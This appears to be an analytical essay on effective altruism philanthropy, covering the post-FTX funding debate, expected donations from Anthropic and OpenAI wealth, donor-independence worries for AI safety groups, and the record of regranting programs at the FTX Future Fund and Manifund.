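FTX's bankruptcy cut the debate short. In December 2025 the forum user jenn revived it in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, because staff at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, were likely to become rich and many planned to donate. jenn thought the problems of 2022 remained, and quoted a 2024 essay by the writer Ozy. Ozy argued that travel, adventure and famous friends are high-status and that people can mistake them for doing good.

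One commenter admitted feeling influenced by money. Even after FTX crashed, they had been reluctant to insult Bankman-Fried in case he became powerful again. Another thought the discussion was premature because Anthropic's new millionaires would probably keep control of their own giving, as Moskovitz, Tuna and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had, instead of handing their money to the EA community.

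Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, predicted larger sums, with hundreds of billions of dollars in new charitable money coming from AI. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* calculates a total of $370 billion: the OpenAI Foundation's stake of about $220 billion, about $90 billion from Anthropic's co-founders and $60 billion from its staff. If the donors spend 10% a year, that makes $37 billion, and Ransohoff's range goes up to $100 billion.

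The 10% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that the wealthy gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier booms, though he thought Ransohoff's figure could also be far too low. At those rates, $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, was also wary of the estimate because of the record of billionaires who had promised to donate their fortunes.

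An EA Forum post responded to the publicity by asking whether the movement was now "in the vulture-feeding business". Its author, who quoted CitizenTen's warning, thought it unwise to advertise the money so widely. In the comments, the author accepted that new people with little attachment to EA might turn out fine, even if they treated it as just another job, and was more worried about scammers. The post also assumed that donors would spend almost all the money according to EA principles. That is doubtful, because the OpenAI Foundation accounts for about three-fifths of the total and Ransohoff's calculation includes no commitment from the foundation to EA causes.

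Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described three sources of donations. The table's figures for these donations use the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share. The last two figures were adjusted from other share prices.

| Source | Approximate value | What could delay or reduce it |
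|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable for giving the money away |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Limits on selling or giving shares |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding; limits on sales for up to a year |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. The company adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff pledge, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. The first two rows total about $144 billion, down from $156 billion four days earlier because the share price fell. Pollard reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Charities are therefore again planning around wealth that is mostly shares in one company.

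Unlike FTX, Anthropic has a real product and real revenue, as both Transformer and The Next Web pointed out. Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations made from legitimately earned shares.

That answers the worry about fraud, but not a newer one about independence. Some of the likely recipients are AI safety groups that assess or criticise AI companies. A comment on jenn's post argued that such groups might avoid annoying donors who still owned shares in those companies, for example by staying quiet about whether to pause AI development. The companies' real revenue makes this problem worse, since it gives the donors a valuable stake to protect. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic had noted that the company's employees could become major donors to the groups that might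 review its safety claims.

Groups differ on whether they take money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and FAR AI had no published policy on donations from AI company staff. The commenter on jenn's post suggested that groups disclose how much of their money comes from people with a large stake in AI, and cap that share. The commenter also suggested that the most sensitive groups refuse major gifts from such donors, and that other funders could give these groups enough money in advance that they would not need to worry about the next grant.

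## Did regranting spread power, and how has the model fared since FTX collapsed?

Supporters of regranting wanted it to reduce the control that a few full-time grantmakers had over EA's money, and to spend that money quickly. *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, an EA Forum post, argued that it is absurd to expect even good grantmakers to spot every project worth funding. Each knows only certain fields, cities and people. Having several funders also lets someone with an unusual idea try another if the first says no.

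Manifund (2026), which now runs its own regranting program, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. A part-time grantmaker can start with the few best projects they know about, while the professional has already funded theirs.

The Future Fund's staff thought the program was working. Beckstead and colleagues expected it to save even more staff time compared with the open call in future, because much of the work so far had gone into setting it up. They also liked that regrantors covered the staff's blind spots. One regrantor told them that having a budget had changed how they thought. When they noticed that something good was missing from the world, they now asked how they could make it happen. The staff picked the testimonials, so these show what the program did for some of its keenest members.

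The Fund kept a veto over every regrant to guard against the unilateralist's curse. That veto became central to the argument over whether the program had spread any power.

### Who controlled the money?

A few days after FTX collapsed, Deogin (2022) asked in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* why EA left so much to a small, unaccountable group. In the comments, Greg Colbourn said very few people controlled the vast bulk of EA's funds. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that this wasn't true of the Future Fund, which had a large regranting program. Colbourn replied that regrantors had influence but not control. Five staff members could veto any regrant, and presumably the four people on the board could overrule the staff.

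Colbourn had taken part in the program, recommending grants without a budget. The staff approved 11 of his 21 recommendations, which made up 32% of the total value he recommended. He assumed that people with budgets did better. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, had spoken to only one regrantor, who seemed to be looking mainly for grants the staff would approve, but the Fund's pay rules encouraged this behaviour.

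David Manheim, a former regrantor, called regranting "the single biggest push to decentralize funding EA has ever seen" in a January 2023 comment on joshcmorrison's *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* (2023). He thought it was crazy to say that the FTX Foundation's key problem was centralisation. He acknowledged that he was biased, and he also thought the program was completely unacceptable because some of the money was stolen.

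MichaelStJules, another commenter, agreed with Manheim about longtermist grants but argued that FTX's founders had already made a larger decision, to put most of the money into longtermism instead of global poverty or animal welfare. Chris Leong replied that EA was moving towards longtermism anyway, and that a successful program would probably have influenced funding for other causes. MichaelStJules doubted this, because some of the best global health charities could still use more money, so a regrantor in that field would have to find something better than a well-tested option.

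The Fund's figures support parts of both positions. By mid-June 2022, regrantors had directed about 23% of its money and staff-led grants accounted for 55%. The staff also decided on the rest, through the open call. But the regrantors' share varied enormously by subject:

| Subject | All Future Fund grants | Directed by regrantors | Regrantors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | $20M | $11M | about 55% |
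| Effective altruism | $34M | $7M | about 21% |
| Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes | $30M | $1M | about 3% |

Regrantors therefore had a large say over AI grants and almost none over biosecurity.

Based on the staff's 80% estimate, regrants that depended on deferring to a regrantor's judgement made up less than 5% of everything the Fund had granted. But without the program, the staff would not have known about most of the regrants. Manheim was probably right that EA had never tried anything like the program on this scale, but it gave regrantors much more influence over which projects the staff saw than over which ones the staff would accept.

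Colbourn pointed out that a funder could go further and give regrantors the money to spend as they liked. He was torn about this because he still took the unilateralist's curse seriously and did not know how to solve it.

### What the collapse did to grantees

Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded them. They expected the Fund to break many of its promises. All five offered to answer grantees' questions in a personal capacity. Bloomberg estimated that grantees stood to lose about $90 million in unpaid grants.

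Grantees who had already received their money worried instead that they might be asked to return it, even if they had spent it on rent or salaries. American bankruptcy law allows the people winding up a failed company to reclaim, or "claw back", some of the payments it made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund lasted only nine months, so all its grants fell within that period.

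Regranting affected who was exposed to these losses. About two-thirds of the regrants were under $50,000, and more than 30 paid for individuals to train or change careers. A person who has left a job because of a promised grant usually can't fall back on reserves or other donors, as an established charity often can. The program had more than 100 regrantors, but their money all came from one source, and they brought in many small recipients who were badly placed to cope when that source failed.

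In May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed, a reader commenting on Beckstead's post about the FTX Foundation asked whether it was a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the Future Fund's name. The reader liked FTX and was grateful for the Fund's work, but wrote that if the company had a big scandal, EA could suffer for it, whether or not it deserved to. Nobody from the Fund answered. Someone later recorded that on 22 September the comment was eighth of 16 on the page, so readers had noticed the question, but it had not seemed urgent to them.

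Some people had stronger doubts and took the money anyway. A member of Lightcone, which had a Future Fund grant, wrote in the comments on the resignation letter that almost everyone they had talked to in EA's leadership thought Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. The commenter still thought it was acceptable to take money from people they considered immoral, and that doing so left more of other funders' money for other projects. They also expected FTX's money to come with more freedom. Lightcone went elsewhere for a property loan, which would have tied it to a funder for much longer.

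Another commenter suggested that grantees with reservations state them publicly when they accept a grant. This would have helped people who were about to give up a job for a grant and had no access to the private warnings.

### Cremer's case for stronger institutions

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who studied at Oxford, warned about concentrated power in EA before FTX failed. In February 2022, the month the Future Fund launched, she gave MacAskill a list of proposed reforms. They included rewards for whistleblowers and for people who disagreed with leaders, reporting of conflicts of interest, less reliance on EA donors, and democratic control of grants. She later emailed him steps for testing decentralised grantmaking, but she says nothing came of either the list or the email.

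After the collapse, Cremer argued in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that people in EA were to blame for failing to build "an environment in which they could be wrong safely", rather than for misjudging Bankman-Fried. Well-meaning people will sometimes trust the wrong person, so in her view institutions should restrain risk through measures such as outside audits, disclosure and shared decisions. She admitted that standard safeguards are not enough, because Enron had thorough conflict-of-interest reporting and evaded it.

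In a comment on joshcmorrison's post, Cremer called it great that FTX had tried regranting, but suspected that pressure to spend quickly was part of the reason. She also said that, as far as she knew, the Fund had collected no data on how well regranting worked. That was too harsh, since the Fund had published some figures, though its staff resigned soon after their fuller review was due to start.

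Regranting also differs from what she wanted. The research she cited found that large, diverse groups tend to decide well when they deliberate together. A regrantor decides alone, after the donor's staff have chosen who gets a budget, so evidence for group deliberation is weak evidence for regranting.

Jan Kulveit, one of her sharper critics on the forum, doubted that her reforms would have changed much at FTX. American law already protected whistleblowers there and offered them rewards that could reach millions of dollars, so he thought an EA scheme would have added little. Nanda guessed that only four people at the top of FTX and its sister trading firm Alameda knew about the fraud. Kulveit also asked who would get to vote on grants in a democratic system, since EA has no membership list.

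The argument about whether EA could diversify its donors was more evenly balanced. Kulveit thought a movement could not diversify its donors the way an investor diversifies shares, because the richest people hold most of the wealth, and that the only way to have much less FTX money was to refuse it. Another commenter, Jason, added that a collective refusal would need a blacklist of people who accepted the money anyway, which would give great power to whoever kept the list. Denkenberger replied that most charitable money does not come from billionaires. He thought EA would have had a broader base if the Centre for Effective Altruism had not spent several years neglecting Giving What We Can, which encourages ordinary earners to pledge part of their income.

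Kulveit's objections are strong against the claim that Cremer's reforms would have exposed the fraud, but weaker against her more modest claim that openness would have limited the damage. Some precautions don't require votes on grants. People who knew about the private warnings could have accepted less money, kept a reserve or stayed in their jobs. One reader of Deogin's post also suggested that someone with accounting expertise should at least ask to see a huge new donor's balance sheet.

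The fraud is good evidence against depending on one donor whose finances nobody has checked. We can learn very little from it about whether regrantors choose good projects, because the collapse hurt grantees chosen by staff in the same way. The best evidence on regranting itself comes from a program that has lasted long enough for the results of its grants to be known.

### Manifund's smaller version

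Manifund launched its regranting program in 2023 and credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model. Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a prediction market company in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million through its regrantors. That investment therefore helped produce the program's successor, but it is weak evidence of how the other regrants turned out.

Manifund started with 14 regrantors, who had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Manifund did not pay them for their work, because it suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives. The regrantors' names were public, so outsiders could question who was chosen. One commenter objected that a regrantor with a $50,000 budget was the partner of Austin Chen, who helped run the program. Chen replied that they were now married, that she worked on the website, and that the two of them had budgets mainly to test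 it.

Manifund's first round still depended heavily on one anonymous donor, who gave $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million available. Manifund has since looked for more donors, and in 2026 it asked regrantors who work at AI companies to pay for part of their own budgets. It still chooses regrantors from a fairly close-knit group. Manifund (2025) said that many of the first ten regrantors it announced for 2025 had started out as its grantees, including people from Epoch AI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Manifund regards a new budget as a reward for good work, but it also lets people who already have the network's support decide who joins next.

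Manifund's regranting program is small. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and the total since 2023 is $5.2 million. The Future Fund's regrantors had committed six times that total by mid-June 2022. Manifund's results are therefore little evidence of whether the model would work with hundreds of millions of dollars.

Manifund has been unusually open about its less successful choices. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, picked three favourite regrants and three that seemed a poor fit for the program:

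| Recipient | Amount | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, AI safety research | $143,200 | First funding, which let it start months earlier |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Filled a gap that other funders avoided |
| A review of AI safety research | $9,000 | Fast, and attracted other donors |
| Epoch AI, a new benchmark | $200,000 | Secretive, and might speed up AI development |
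| A Center for AI Safety publication | $250,000 | The regrantor ran the organisation |
| SaferAI, AI risk management | $100,000 | Might be growing too fast for its leaders |

The three poor fits received $550,000, nearly three times as much as the three favourites. Chen noticed that the poor fits were mostly large grants to established organisations, each from a single, very busy regrantor. Critics of the Future Fund might have expected this, since the case for regranting rests on small, early grants that other funders would miss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Future Fund's team, was the regrantor behind the Epoch AI grant.

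Manifund did not call these grants bad, and some of the people involved disagreed with the review. Adam Gleave, who funded SaferAI, said it was one of very few groups of its kind to gain any traction in the European Union, and that it could not take money from Coefficient Giving. Dan Hendrycks, who funded his own organisation's publication, pointed out that the publication had been running for only a couple of weeks. He suggested instead judging an earlier grant he had made for a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge in AI models. Manifund listed that grant among its successes in 2026.

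### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside AI models during training. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding in August 2023. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored its founder, Jesse Hoogland, and so knew things about him that most funders did not. This relationship could look like favouritism to an outsider, so the published reasons for the funding matter.

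In a post about the grant, Manifund (2026) asked what the regrantors' contribution would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and they had been investors:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including about $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors.
2. In June 2026 it merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.
3. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.
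4. $32 million is about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. A $143,000 stake that grew 53-fold would be worth $7.6 million.

On this reckoning, one regrant more than repaid the $5.2 million that Manifund had regranted in total.

The 20% is a guess, but the stake would still be worth more than $5.2 million if Timaeus deserved only 14% of the credit.

The calculation also leaves out dilution, which is a bigger problem. When a start-up raises more money, it issues new shares, and the earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction was 20%, three more rounds of funding would have cut the 2023 investors' holding by almost half. The regrantors' stake would then be worth about $3.9 million, less than Manifund's total spending. The stake is worth more than that spending only if Timaeus sold less than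 about 12% a year.

Even a corrected figure would measure funding rather than results. A company's share price depends partly on the profits investors expect, whereas a grant is money that a charity has yet to turn into results. The $160 million shows that Coefficient Giving has high hopes for Resolution, and an expert funder's confidence is some evidence, but it doesn't show that Resolution has made AI any safer. Grants are also likely to grow when funders have more money, as they do now, whether or not the projects have improved.

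The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway. Hoogland said the early money let the team start months sooner, and he was fairly sure the public endorsement helped it win later grants. A head start of a few months could be valuable in a field that moves as fast as AI, but it is a much smaller achievement than a quarter of all of Timaeus's later work.

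Manifund also chose its example after seeing the results. It published the calculation while raising money for its next round, and asks donors to add 5% for its running costs. The six successes in its fundraising post received about $740,000, a seventh of the total. Like MacAskill, Manifund argues that a few big successes can make up for many failures, and this is a reasonable way to fund risky research. But any funder with enough grants can find a few that went well. A fair test would compare all the regrants, including the failures, with what a full-time grantmaker achieved with the same money. Manifund's public record of every regrant makes such a test possible.

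Readers of the Timaeus post wanted to turn the idea into a working system. One suggested that when a large funder backs a project, part of its grant should repay the small funder that backed it first. Small funders would then have a reason to act quickly instead of waiting to see whether someone richer would pay. But they would also have a reason to choose projects the large funder was likely to approve, as Guthmann's regrantor had done in 2022.
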